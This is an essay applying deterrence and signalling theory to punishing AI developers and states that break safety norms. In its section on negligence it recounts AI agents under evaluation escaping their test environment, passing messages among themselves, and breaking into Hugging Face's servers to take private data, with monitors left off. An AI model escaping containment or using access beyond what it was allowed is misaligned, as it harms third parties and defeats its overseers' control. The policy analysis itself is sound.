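# Punishing AI developers and states that break shared safety norms: credibility, signalling, escalation and costs

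## Norms, breaches and punishment: what the terms mean

A shared safety norm is a rule for developing AI safely that several actors accept, or that others expect them to follow, whether or not it is law. Typical norms call for testing models for dangerous abilities before release, guarding them against theft, and halting work when safeguards are not ready. Following these rules takes time and money, so a developer that skips them may pull ahead of those that don't. Somebody may therefore have to punish those who break them. Much of the vocabulary comes from deterrence theory, which strategists developed mainly for nuclear weapons between the late 1940s and the 1960s, and some comes from the philosophy of social norms.

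The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) sets out the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, on which people prefer to follow a norm if they expect others to follow it and believe that others think they ought to. A laboratory follows a norm in this sense if it tests its models because its rivals do and would object if it stopped, but not if it tests purely because testing is good engineering. On this account, a norm can disappear without anyone repealing it, once enough developers stop believing that the others comply.

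Current AI safety norms differ considerably in how firmly they bind. Some are law. The European Union's AI Act, for example, places general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (the usual measure of training computation) in a category of systemic risk. Others exist only as treaty proposals. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews these and proposes its own treaty, under which developers above a computation threshold would face audits and an international network of safety institutes could order a pause.

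Companies also write policies for themselves. A primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy institute, describes their usual form as an "if-then commitment": if a model has capability X, safeguard Y must be in place, and if it is not, the company delays. By mid-2024 Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published detailed policies of this sort, and sixteen companies had jointly pledged to write something similar. The voluntary White House Accord of September 2026 is also a joint pledge.

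### The dilemma in one table

A breach, or defection, means breaking a shared norm, usually to gain speed or advantage over those who keep it. The temptation to defect is easiest to see with two developers and made-up payoffs. In each cell of the table, the first number is developer A's payoff and the second is developer B's.

| | B keeps the norm | B breaches |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the norm | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
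| A breaches | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B keeps the norm, A gets 1 by keeping it too and 2 by breaching it. If B breaches, A gets −1 by keeping the norm and 0 by breaching it. Either way, A does better by 1 if it breaches, and B faces the same payoffs. So both breach and get 0, though each would have got 1 if both had kept the norm. This is the prisoner's dilemma. One long-standing view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Edna Ullmann-Margalit among others, is that norms backed by sanctions exist to get people out of it.

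The table covers only one round between two identical players, and it leaves out the public, who may suffer most from a careless release. It also overstates what a developer that fears its own accident would gain from a breach. But it does isolate the gain from a breach that a punishment must outweigh, which is 1.

### Punishment, denial and credibility

Punishment means loss or harm that one actor deliberately imposes on another because of a breach. Punishments for companies range from fines, to exclusion from a market or joint body, to losing access to chips, cloud computing or other firms' models. Alan Rozenshtein, a senior editor at Lawfare, has argued that the export-control system is already a de facto kill switch for frontier models and has serious due process problems. States can face economic sanctions and, in the extreme case, force.

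Deterrence by punishment works by threatening a penalty larger than the gain from a breach. Suppose every breach brings a penalty of size F. A developer that breaches alone then gets 2 − F, compared with 1 for keeping the norm, so the threat deters only if F is greater than 1. If F is exactly 1, the developer is indifferent. The same threshold applies if the other side is already breaching, because the gain from a breach is also 1 in that case.

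Few breaches come to light with certainty. If the punisher detects a breach with probability p, the expected penalty is pF, and the condition becomes pF > 1. At a detection chance of one half, the penalty has to exceed 2, twice what it was. At one in ten it has to exceed 10. (This assumes that the breaker cares only about averages and keeps its gain even when caught. A punisher who catches the breach early enough to take the gain away can manage with less.)

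By the same arithmetic, a remedy that only takes back a company's extra profit of 1 is a penalty of 1. The company is then indifferent to breaking the norm if detection is certain, and still expects to gain from breaking it if detection is uncertain.

The developer must also believe that the punisher will act on a breach it detects. Credibility is how far others believe that a threat will be carried out. It depends on capability, which is whether the punisher can impose the penalty, and on will, which is whether it would do so given what it would lose by punishing. If q is the believed chance that a detected breach is punished, the condition is pqF > 1. When p, the chance of detection, and q are both one half, the penalty F must exceed 4. A punisher that can't increase F can still raise p by inspecting more, or q by becoming known for following through.

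Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it likely to fail. Suppose a failed breach leaves the developer with 0 because its effort gained nothing. A lone breach that succeeds with probability s is then worth 2s, and if s is below one half, the developer does better to keep the norm, even with no penalty. Denial and punishment can also be combined. At s = ¾ a breach is worth 1.5, so a penalty of just over 0.5 that is certain to follow is enough to deter it. *Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment* (Nakao, 2019) studies how a defender should split military resources between the two, where denial raises the chance of beating back an attack and punishment increases the attacker's losses through damage to civilian assets.

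The same instrument can serve as denial or punishment. A chip embargo is denial if it keeps a developer from training a forbidden model and punishment if it is imposed after the model appears, although it may then also keep the developer from training the next one.

### Punisher, target and bystander

Every punishment has a punisher, who imposes the penalty, and a target, who suffers it. It may also have bystanders, third parties who see the punishment and may change their own conduct. For example, on 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a break-in that July. AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for others. California is the would-be punisher and OpenAI the target. The obvious bystanders are Anthropic and Meta, which had both said that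 their own models had hacked real-world systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

A punisher may simply want the target to stop. Strategists call this compellence, as opposed to deterrence. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* records that, after the break-in, a coalition of state attorneys general demanded that OpenAI stop the testing that had led to it until the company could show that such tests were safe.

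Or the punisher may want to deter others from doing the same thing later. Bonta's suit mixes the two purposes. He seeks a court order that would change OpenAI's practices, along with civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). If a court counted one violation for each of the roughly eighty losses of control that OpenAI is said to have reported, the penalties would come to about $200,000 per defendant, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. A court might count quite differently, since Bonta also attacks the company's public statements. Still, if the suit deters other laboratories, it would probably be more through the court order and the demand that OpenAI give up profits from the practices at issue (Associated Press, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered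 Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*).

The two motives call for different punishments. To stop a breach in progress, a private threat may be best, because the target can back down without embarrassment, and the punisher should lift the penalty once the target complies. To deter others, the penalty has to be visible, and those who see it have to connect it with the breach and expect the same response to a breach of their own. A punishment can therefore fail to stop the breach but still deter others, for example if the target never yields but three other developers quietly restore their testing. It can also stop the breach without deterring anyone else, if the target yields in a settlement whose terms nobody else learns.

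This second motive matters most when the punisher is a dominant actor, meaning a state, coalition or company powerful enough to punish others largely on its own. Such an actor may punish a breach that would not otherwise be worth the trouble, because doing so might prevent others.

Bystanders may draw a different lesson from a punishment than the one intended. A government can use a safety norm as a pretext for hurting a company it dislikes, and a company can use one against a competitor. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. If Anthropic and Meta agree with him, they may conclude that avoiding Bonta's attention matters more than following the norm.

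### Four hard cases

All of this assumes that people can recognise a breach when they see one. Often they can't, or not without an argument.

Suppose a company promises to test every new model for the ability to guide a novice through building a biological weapon, then knowingly releases one untested to beat a rival's launch. This is about as clear as a breach can be, even if the model turns out to be harmless, because the company promised to run the test. But promises vary in how precise they are. According to the Carnegie Endowment primer, in 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic tied particular safeguards to particular levels of capability, while Google DeepMind left safeguards to be chosen case by case. A precise promise is easier to break than a vague one, so a punisher who goes only by the text will punish most severely the companies that committed to the most, which would discourage such commitments.

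**Harm through negligence.** The Hugging Face incident belongs here, and it is a harder case. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), no human directed the attack. To measure how well its models could exploit software flaws, the company ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have. The agents found ways onto the internet and searched other companies' machines for answers to the test. They reached dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI admitted its part five days later. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told The Record that he saw "no malicious intent" (*OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*).

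If a breach has to be intentional, unintended violations don't count. Criminal law tends to require intent. Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* points out that the main American computer-crime statute does, and the law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, finds the same of Britain's 1990 law, which may not cover someone who carelessly or recklessly releases a system that does the damage.

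But a norm can also demand care. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) quotes the European Union's abandoned AI liability directive, which defined a duty of care as "a required standard of conduct" for avoiding damage to protected interests. By such a standard, OpenAI's account is fairly damaging. In late May, a team inside the company saw unauthorised internet access and agents leaving messages for one another. Axios reports that on 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert and the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. These tests ran without the monitors that read a model's reasoning, which OpenAI used widely elsewhere. OpenAI believes the current version of those monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Removing a model's refusals may be necessary to measure what it can do, but it is much harder to see how leaving the monitors off helped.

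There are arguments against calling OpenAI negligent. It had tested the enclosure, and the agents escaped by chaining together previously unknown flaws. The people who handled a related outage in early July did not know what the other team had seen in May. Hindsight also makes scattered signals look like a pattern. OpenAI wrote in its technical report, as quoted by Axios, that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in its summary of the same day it wrote "should have". The wording matters because a finding of negligence depends on whether OpenAI should have responded earlier, and not just on whether it could have.

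In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed the signs and broke its own internal policies. No court has ruled on these allegations, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes. Bonta's legal claims are unfair competition and public nuisance, not negligence as such, so even a win would not settle what care the norm requires.

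It seems right to count serious carelessness as a breach, because otherwise a developer could escape the norm by not looking for risks. The deterrence condition still applies, but the choice to influence is now how much care to take, and the chance of detection is the chance that carelessness causes harm somebody notices. That chance may be low. If one careless test in ten does visible damage, and nobody checks the other nine, the penalty has to exceed ten times what the developer saves by being careless in one test. Two legal approaches would make a penalty more likely, though both would sometimes punish a developer that was careful. Anat Lior, a law professor, told Axios that courts could infer fault from the circumstances, as they might when a self-driving car runs a red light (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026). Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous.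 Let's Treat It That Way*, would treat advanced AI as an ultrahazardous activity, which traditionally means that whoever runs it pays for the harm, largely regardless of how careful they were.

Anthropic rewrote its own pledge in February 2026, when it dropped a promise to pause development if its safeguards fell short. A company that changes its policy before acting hasn't violated the policy's wording. Whether it has broken a norm depends on whether anyone else was relying on the promise, because one party can't amend a norm that rests on shared expectations. In the table, if A breaches in secret while B holds back, A gets 2 and B gets −1. If A announces the change and B has time to respond, both get 0, so notice spares B the loss and removes A's advantage from breaching alone. An open change made well before the promise starts to constrain the company therefore looks like withdrawal from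 a norm, while a quiet change made the week the promise becomes burdensome looks like a breach, even if the policy was formally changed first. Punishing every withdrawal would be a mistake, since companies would respond by promising less.

A treaty ordinarily binds only the states that consent to it, and on that view a state that never accepted the norm cannot breach it. Yet its conduct can do the same damage to those who hold back, who still get −1. Scholefield and colleagues report the usual case for international rules, which is that harm from AI crosses borders and that competition between states can lead them to neglect safety. That is a good reason to want the state in the agreement, and perhaps to put pressure on it, but a state that refuses to join has not broken a promise.

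There is also a practical problem, because nobody could say what the state had violated. The treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would start regulating at thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations of training computation, a ten-thousandfold range. A red line is a stated or implied limit whose crossing triggers a response. Without an agreed red line, a penalty against an outsider is simply coercion. It may still work, but bystanders learn from it that a powerful state gets its way, and learn much less about what happens to those who accept a norm and then break it.

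## Why a dominant actor may punish at a loss

Punishing a breach can harm the punisher more than the breach did. A government that shuts a developer out of its market loses tax revenue, the use of the developer's models and possibly the cooperation of the developer's home country. The usual argument for punishing anyway is that other developers and states will treat the punishment as evidence of what would happen to them, and that preventing further breaches is worth more than the loss.

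The case for punishing at a loss depends heavily on how many other developers the punishment might deter. Suppose, for illustration, that punishing a breach does the state 10 units of harm and undoes only 4 units of the harm from the breach, for a net loss of 6. Eight other developers might each commit a similar breach later, and each breach would do the state 5 units of harm. To break even, the punishment has to lower the chance of each breach by 15 percentage points, since 8 × 5 × 0.15 = 6. With only two other developers, the chance has to fall by 60 points. With only one, the state can't break even, because preventing that breach for certain would save just 5 units.

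Any of these premises can fail. A state that profits from punishing would do so anyway, so bystanders learn little about whether it would punish at a loss. The most criticized premise is that observers who see an actor punish once will infer that it will punish again. Game theorists have asked whether rational observers have any reason to infer this, and political scientists have asked whether governments actually do.

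### The chain store paradox

The economist Reinhard Selten raised the theoretical objection in 1978 with an example that *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited* (Trockel, 1986) sets out in detail. A chain store has a branch in each of 20 towns, and each town has one possible competitor. The competitors decide in turn whether to open a shop, and everyone sees what happened in the earlier towns. If a competitor stays out, the chain earns 5 in that town and the competitor earns 1 by using its money elsewhere. If the competitor enters, both earn 2 if the chain accepts it and 0 if the chain starts a price war.

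A price war therefore costs the chain 2, and each competitor it scares off is worth 3, so fighting early seems profitable. In Trockel's example, the chain fights the first seven entrants, which scares off the next nine. It earns 45, even if it gets nothing in the last four towns, while a chain that accepts every entrant earns 40.

In the last town, the chain has no later competitors to deter, so a price war would only lose it 2, and it accepts the entrant. The last competitor can work this out and enters whatever happened in the other 19 towns. A price war in town 19 therefore can't affect town 20, so the chain has no reason to fight in town 19 either. The same reasoning applies to town 18 and so on back to the first, so every competitor enters and the chain never fights.

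This reasoning, from the last move to the first, is called backward induction. Milgrom and Roberts (1982) point out in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* that, by this reasoning, an entrant that has watched the chain fight every previous entrant should still expect it not to fight. Selten called the result a paradox because he thought well-informed people would not behave this way.

A dominant state would not punish any breaches of safety norms if everyone knew how many breaches were possible and that punishing them would leave the state worse off. Nobody would believe its threats to punish.

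The induction works only if there is a last town. Milgrom and Roberts show that if the game has no end, a chain can sensibly fight every entrant even though everyone knows its motives. With Selten's payoffs, a chain that fights earns 0 now and 5 in each later round, while one that gives in earns 2 in every round. If each round has a fixed chance of being followed by another, fighting pays when that chance exceeds 40%, because 5 × 0.4 = 2. But always giving in is also consistent with rational play, as are countless patterns in between, so an open-ended contest makes punishment for reputation's sake possible but gives little reason to predict it.

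### How a little doubt restores the motive

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, keep the known end but drop the assumption that everyone knows the punisher's motives. In their model, a challenger that stays out gets 0. One that goes ahead gains b if the punisher tolerates it and loses 1 − b if the punisher fights. An ordinary punisher, called reluctant here, loses 1 if it fights and gets a, which is more than 1, in a round without a challenge. There is a small chance that the punisher is instead committed, meaning that it would rather fight than tolerate a challenge even when no one is watching. Only the punisher knows its type.

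Take b = 0.5, so that a challenger gains 0.5 if its breach goes unpunished and loses 0.5 if it is punished. With one challenger left, a reluctant punisher has no reputation to protect and tolerates the breach. Only a committed punisher would punish, so the challenger doesn't breach if it thinks the punisher is more than 50% likely to be committed.

With two challengers left, a reluctant punisher can gain by fighting, because tolerating the breach reveals its type and the last challenger then goes ahead. Suppose the challengers think there is a 30% chance that it is committed. If it always fought, a fight would carry no information, so the belief would stay at 30% and the last challenger would go ahead anyway. If it never fought, a single fight would prove commitment, and the punisher would gain much more from that than it lost by fighting. So it fights some of the time, just often enough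 that a fight raises the belief from 30% to the 50% needed to deter the last challenger. This requires the overall chance of a fight to be 0.3 / 0.5 = 60%. A challenger facing a 60% chance of a fight expects to lose 0.1, so it stays out.

In this two-challenger round, the chance of a fight is twice the challenger's belief, so the challenger stays out whenever that belief is above 25%. One round earlier, the threshold halves again to 12.5%. With n challengers left, the next one stays out if its belief exceeds bⁿ. The right-hand column below shows the results of the same formula for a more tempting breach, where the challenger gains 0.9 if tolerated and loses 0.1 if fought.

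| Challengers left | Belief needed to deter, b = 0.5 | Belief needed to deter, b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0001% | 12% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 35% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 73% |
| 2 | 25% | 81% |
| 1 | 50% | 90% |

Kreps and Wilson's own illustration agrees with the middle column. They find that if challengers see a one-in-a-thousand chance of commitment and more than ten rounds remain, the next one stays out, because even a reluctant punisher would be certain to fight. (With exactly ten left the challenger still stays out, but by a hair. The threshold is 1 in 1,024, and a reluctant punisher would fight only about half the time.)

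In another of their examples, 20 challengers start out believing there is a 10% chance that the punisher prefers fighting to tolerating a challenge. The first 17 stay out without a fight. The eighteenth goes ahead, because with three challengers left, that belief would have to be above 12.5% to deter it. If the punisher tolerates the challenge, the last two go ahead too. If the punisher fights, the belief rises to 25%, and the nineteenth is indifferent between going ahead and staying out. So a reluctant punisher that plays this well rarely has to fight to deter challengers, at least until near the end.

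Milgrom and Roberts reach similar results from a different kind of doubt. In their model, fighting is unprofitable in any single market, but entrants see a small chance that the firm fights by habit and another small chance that it never fights. Entrants also differ in how good their alternatives are, so some may test the firm by entering. For example, every entrant might earn at least 0.75 by staying out, 1 by entering if the firm accepts the entry, and 0 if the firm fights it. A firm that always fights will then face at most four entrants if the chance of habitual fighting is one in a thousand, and at most fourteen if it is one in a billion, however many potential entrants there are.

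Doubt about what challengers know can also lead a punisher to fight at a loss. In one of Milgrom and Roberts's examples, the punisher dislikes fighting and the first challenger knows it, but the punisher can't tell whether the next challenger knows it too. Fighting loses the punisher 0.2 and has an even chance of keeping the next challenger out, which is worth 1. The punisher therefore expects to gain 0.3 by fighting, and the first challenger knows this and stays out. By this logic, a leaked memo showing that a government dreads imposing sanctions might do limited damage to its threats, but a public admission could ruin them, because every developer would hear it and know that the others had too.

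Trockel offers a way out of the paradox that doesn't rely on doubt about motives. He has the chain choose its response before it learns whether the competitor has entered. If the competitor guesses that the chain has planned a price war and stays out, the chain loses nothing by having planned one. Trockel concedes that this guess is hardly plausible in a game of one or two rounds, but it becomes more plausible with more rounds. A state that writes down its penalties in advance is in a somewhat similar position, though it gains little by doing so if it can drop them once a breach has happened.

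These models prove less than they may seem to. Kreps and Wilson admit that reputation is powerful in their model partly because a single act of tolerance destroys it for good. Real observers may forgive one lapse, which would make each punishment less valuable to the punisher. They also suspect that a modeller could get almost any behaviour out of such a game by choosing the right small doubt. This seems to me the more serious concession, because the argument then depends on what bystanders actually suspect about the punisher rather than on the mathematics.

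### When few chances to breach remain

Deterrence in these models depends on the number of remaining chances to breach, which can differ a lot from the number of developers. Kreps and Wilson find the same result for one rival with many opportunities as for many rivals with one each. Five developers that each release four models a year have 20 chances a year in total, and at the values in the 0.5 column, even a very small doubt would deter breaches at nearly all of them.

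The reputational motive for punishing weakens as fewer occasions remain on which a reputation for toughness could deter anyone. Suppose everyone expects the next generation of models to decide permanently who leads. A reputation for toughness then has no further use, so a reluctant punisher has no reputational reason to act, and its rivals can see that. This is a problem for anyone who relies on reputation to enforce AI safety norms, because the motive is weakest for the breach that matters most. The punisher may have other reasons to respond to a breach on that scale, such as taking away what the breaker gained.

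Impatience has a similar effect. Kreps and Wilson show that a reluctant punisher tolerates the first challenge if it cares too little about later rounds. With Selten's payoffs, this happens when it values the next round at less than 40% of the current one, which is also the threshold in the game without an end. A government facing an election or a company short of money could easily be that impatient.

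A larger temptation to breach also makes deterrence harder. In the b = 0.9 column, even with ten challengers remaining, a challenger stays out only if it thinks the punisher is at least 35% likely to be committed. If the gain from a breach exceeds the penalty, a challenger goes ahead even if it expects the punisher to fight, so no reputation can deter it. A dominant actor therefore can't make up for weak penalties just by punishing consistently.

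All this assumes that only the punisher has a reputation to protect. Kreps and Wilson also consider a single rival that wants to look undeterrable. The two sides then play a game of chicken, in which each keeps fighting in the hope that the other will give in first. Suppose ten rounds remain and a quiet round is worth 2 to the punisher. It will accept a loss of 1 to fight for another round if there is about a 5% chance that the rival gives in, because it would then gain 2 a round for ten rounds. Once the fight is under way, a reluctant side can expect to do no better by continuing than by giving in at once. If both sides are committed, neither ever gives in.

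A rival that will face the punisher only once has much less reason to hold out. The case for punishing at a loss is therefore stronger against a small developer with one product than against a rival state, which expects to face the punisher again and has its own audience watching how it responds.

### Do governments infer resolve from past acts?

In international relations, resolve usually means willingness to risk war for a goal. American leaders have often assumed that other states keep track of American resolve. President Truman justified intervening in Korea by arguing that failing to respond would invite aggression elsewhere, and the strategist Thomas Schelling built much of early deterrence theory on the same idea. Several scholars later looked for evidence for it and found little.

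*Revisiting Reputation* (Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, 2015) summarises these sceptics' work before disagreeing with it. Ted Hopf found that Soviet leaders did not treat American conduct in peripheral regions as a guide to what the United States would do in Europe or East Asia. Jonathan Mercer used psychology to argue in a 1996 book that when an adversary backs down, leaders attribute this to circumstances rather than to the adversary's character. In case studies published in 2005, Daryl Press found no evidence that Nazi leaders in the 1930s or American policymakers during the Cold War used an opponent's record of backing down to predict what it would do. They looked at the opponent's power and at what it had at stake.

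In Mercer's theory, a state can gain a reputation for resolve because adversaries attribute unwelcome firmness to its character. If he is right, a dominant actor might gain something by punishing a breach but would lose little by leaving it unpunished. That would undercut the common claim that inaction destroys credibility.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo think the sceptics looked for evidence of reputation in the wrong place. Past conduct changes what others believe about a state's interests, so a leader who says an opponent "doesn't care enough to fight" may be relying on the opponent's reputation without mentioning any earlier crisis. Much of this reasoning also happens before a crisis begins. Before Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, its foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, had concluded from Suez and Rhodesia that Britain would not use force over such a place. A historian who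 studied only the weeks between the invasion and the arrival of the British fleet would miss this.

They test the idea on a dataset of 2,332 militarised incidents between 1816 and 2001 to see which countries faced new challenges. They code a country as having a bad reputation if it yielded without using force, and a good one if it used force and won. Both reputations fade over ten years. The analysis controls for military capability, alliances, distance, type of government and how many disputes the country had recently been in.

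Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found that a country that had yielded in the previous year was more than twice as likely to be challenged as one that had not yielded for ten years. A country with no victory in the past ten years was 50% more likely to be challenged than one that had won the year before. The result for yielding held when they used another dataset of crises and when they compared each pair of countries only with itself over time.

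When Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo left out the country to which the state had yielded, yielding still raised the risk of a challenge by about 60%, compared with over 100% when that country was included. Third parties therefore did seem to draw a lesson, which is the result most relevant to the argument about punishment. Yielding over territory made a new territorial challenge more than fifteen times as likely, while yielding over anything else had a much smaller effect that was not statistically significant. A change of leader made no detectable difference.

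Suppose that, in the example at the start of this section, each developer has a 10% chance of breaching if the state punishes. If the bystander figure of a 60% increase holds, the chance is 16% when the state does not punish. Punishing then lowers each developer's chance by 6 percentage points. With eight developers, this saves the state 2.4, but the state loses 6 by punishing, so it would need 20 developers watching to break even. The exact figure is unreliable because border clashes are a poor guide to AI development. But even if punishing deters other developers, the effect may be too small to justify the loss, which is easy to forget when the debate is about whether reputation matters at all.

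These findings also don't directly cover punishment at a loss. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo count only clear cases, and they acknowledge that a country that fights and loses may look weak or determined, depending on who is watching. They also accept that a victory could build a reputation for strength as well as for resolve. A penalty that harms the punisher and fails to change the target's behaviour is closer to the ambiguous cases they left out than to a military victory.

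Evidence from other areas mostly suggests that reputation matters. *What American Credibility Myth?*, a War on the Rocks essay by the same two scholars, says that governments that make concessions to separatist rebels are more likely to face further challenges than those that hold firm. Barbara Walter's 2006 research on separatism is the best-known work on that question. The essay also mentions evidence that reputation matters when states impose economic sanctions, and Timothy Peterson published a study of American sanctions threats in 2013. Both settings are closer to AI enforcement than war is, because one government faces a series of similar challengers or makes a series of similar threats.

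A critic replying to Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo in War on the Rocks agreed that a country's record probably influences potential adversaries, but denied that the United States must intervene in one country to coerce another. The two positions are closer than they sound. Paul Huth and his co-authors had repeatedly found that states which gave way in a crisis fared worse later against the same adversary, and Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's own results are weaker when the actors and issues differ. This suggests that a record of punishing AI safety breaches would affect later breaches, especially by the same developer or state. There is much less reason to think that toughness over tariffs or territory would do so.

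### Punishing only to protect a reputation

A 1965 US Defense Department memo attributed 70% of the case for staying in Vietnam to protecting America's reputation, as Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo recall in their essay. A government that has little direct interest in a fight and continues mainly to protect its reputation has a hard time finding a reason to stop, because evidence that the fight is going badly does not undermine its main argument for continuing. Each new commitment also makes a later retreat more conspicuous.

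Backing down can lead to further fights. In 1975, soon after the fall of South Vietnam, President Ford responded aggressively when Cambodia seized the American container ship Mayaguez, partly to show that the United States still had resolve. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo cite a study by Joe Clare and Vesna Danilovic which found that, among long-standing rivals, countries that had backed down were more likely to start a later dispute. An assessment of a punishment's risks should therefore include the chance that it fails and that the punisher then looks for another dispute in which to show its resolve.

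The reputational argument is also too easy to make, because someone is always watching, whether the breach is a late safety report or a stolen model. The arithmetic at the start of this section gives some protection against overusing the argument, since the punisher has to specify who is watching, how many chances they have to commit a breach, and how much this punishment would change their behaviour. If the answers are vague, the punisher probably has another motive or hasn't thought it through. A smaller penalty may also be enough. A state that imposes a modest fine for every late report shows that it enforces the rule, and it can keep doing so for years.

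A dominant actor may still have reason to punish at a loss. If it acts only when the single case justifies it, it will let every small breach go, and developers will learn to keep their breaches small. In Kreps and Wilson's model, a reputation for punishing can also work even if bystanders realise that the punisher may be acting only to protect that reputation, because they still expect the punisher to fight while many rounds remain. But a punisher that misjudges how many rounds are left, or how much it will lose in each fight, can lose more than its reputation is worth.

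### A reputation for what?

The chain store in these models protects a monopoly. Its competitors have broken no rule, and by fighting them it keeps prices high for everyone else. Milgrom and Roberts conclude that competition authorities should not dismiss predatory pricing as too irrational to happen. The mechanism that could make a safety norm credible can therefore also keep rivals out of a market.

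A dominant actor in AI that punishes a rival will usually want both to enforce a norm and to protect its lead. If the leading state cuts a rival off from chips after an unsafe release, the cutoff serves both aims. Bystanders may conclude that the state punishes unsafe releases, or that it punishes any rival that comes close to catching up.

The difference affects deterrence. Ignoring detection, a threat deters a breach worth 1 if qF > 1, where F is the penalty and q is the believed chance of receiving it. If the developer thinks there is also a chance r that the dominant actor will penalise it even if it keeps the norm, the condition becomes (q − r)F > 1. With a penalty of 4 and q at 0.5, the threat deters if r is zero, since 0.5 × 4 = 2. If r is 0.3, the developer does better to breach, since 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. A reputation for hurting rivals can therefore make the norm harder to enforce, even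 if everyone believes the threats. Huth's research supports this, as it often found that states which had bullied their opponents in past crises also did worse later.

Defenders of a dominant actor may reply that holding others back reduces the risk to everyone if the leader is more careful than its rivals and would use its lead to slow down. A particular leader may meet those conditions. But every leader has an interest in claiming that it does, and a bystander has little way of checking until the leader slows down to its own disadvantage.

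The punisher can make its motive clearer by announcing the red line before anyone crosses it, letting an outside body decide whether a breach took place, and lifting the penalty when the target complies. The most convincing step is to apply the same penalty to its own developers and those of its allies, because an actor that cared only about its lead would not accept the resulting losses.

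## How a visible punishment deters others

Bystanders learn more from a punishment when a government that didn't intend to enforce the norm would have been unlikely to impose it. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that a government will enforce a safety norm, and then sees it penalise another developer, as a government that intended to enforce the norm certainly would. If a government with no such intention would also have imposed the penalty, the developer's estimate should stay at 30%. If that government would have done so only half the time, the estimate should rise to 46%, and if only one time in ten, to 81%.

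A costly signal is an act that shows an actor's resolve because an actor without that resolve would find it not worth the cost. The cost has to fall within a certain range. Suppose being believed is worth 5 to a government that means to enforce the norm, but only 2 to one that doesn't, because developers will soon discover its bluff. Only the first government would send a signal that costs 3. Both would send one that costs 1, so developers would learn nothing from it, and neither would send one that costs 6.

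### Sunk costs and tied hands

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) describes two ways a leader can make a signal credible, called sinking costs and tying hands. A signaller bears a sunk cost when it sends the signal and can't recover it later. For example, a cloud company that cuts off a profitable customer after an unsafe release loses the revenue whether or not it punishes the next breach. A signaller that ties its hands bears a cost only if it backs down. A government does this if it announces on television that the next developer to release an untested model will lose its chip licences. If a developer then releases one and the government does nothing, voters and opponents may punish the government for breaking its promise. Political scientists call this an audience cost.

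In the example that opened the previous section, punishing a breach left the state 6 worse off than ignoring it. If the state has publicly promised to punish and would lose 7 by breaking that promise, punishing becomes the better choice by 1. Spending 7 in advance would not change which choice is better, because the money is gone either way and punishing still leaves the state 6 worse off. A sunk cost like this can persuade developers only by showing them what sort of government would spend the money.

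The loss a punisher takes in punishing one breach is a sunk cost when later breaches occur. The punisher may also tie its hands by saying publicly that it would treat anyone else the same way. California's suit against OpenAI probably does a little of both. If the state later ignores a similar break-in by another company's agents, it can't recover the staff time it spent on this suit, and it would look inconsistent because it called the earlier break-in foreseeable.

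In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, even though tying their hands creates a greater risk of war. They also never bluff with either type of signal, meaning that they never send it and then fail to respond when challenged. Fearon acknowledges that the logic that rules out bluffing in the model does not seem to hold in every real case.

Sunk costs are also a weak signal when an insincere actor gains more from being believed than a sincere one. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) asks how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A state that planned to threaten them would gain more from being trusted than a restrained state would, because it needs its adversaries to hold off until it has the advantage. It would therefore match any sunk cost that a restrained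 state would accept.

Patell and Guest write about reassurance, but a similar problem arises when a dominant actor may be punishing others only to protect its lead. Such an actor may value a reputation as the guardian of a safety norm at least as much as a sincere enforcer does, so even a punishment that requires great sacrifice doesn't show which of the two it is. Patell and Guest also warn that a signal sent today is weaker evidence about an actor whose power or intentions may soon change, as those of a leading AI state or company may.

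### Do people believe costly signals?

*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds two more kinds of cost. Instalment costs fall due later whatever the signaller does, like the salaries of a permanent AI inspectorate. The signaller pays reducible costs at once but recovers some or all of them if it carries out the threat. For example, a government might pay to move its agencies off a developer's models before threatening to ban them. If it then imposes the ban, the move is work it would have had to do anyway.

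Quek finds reducible costs in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. President Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantanamo, and Soviet intelligence reported an order for American hospitals to prepare for casualties. That report was among the last intelligence Khrushchev received before he proposed a settlement. Such preparations may do little to help a country win a war, but they reduce its losses from fighting, which makes its threat to fight easier to believe.

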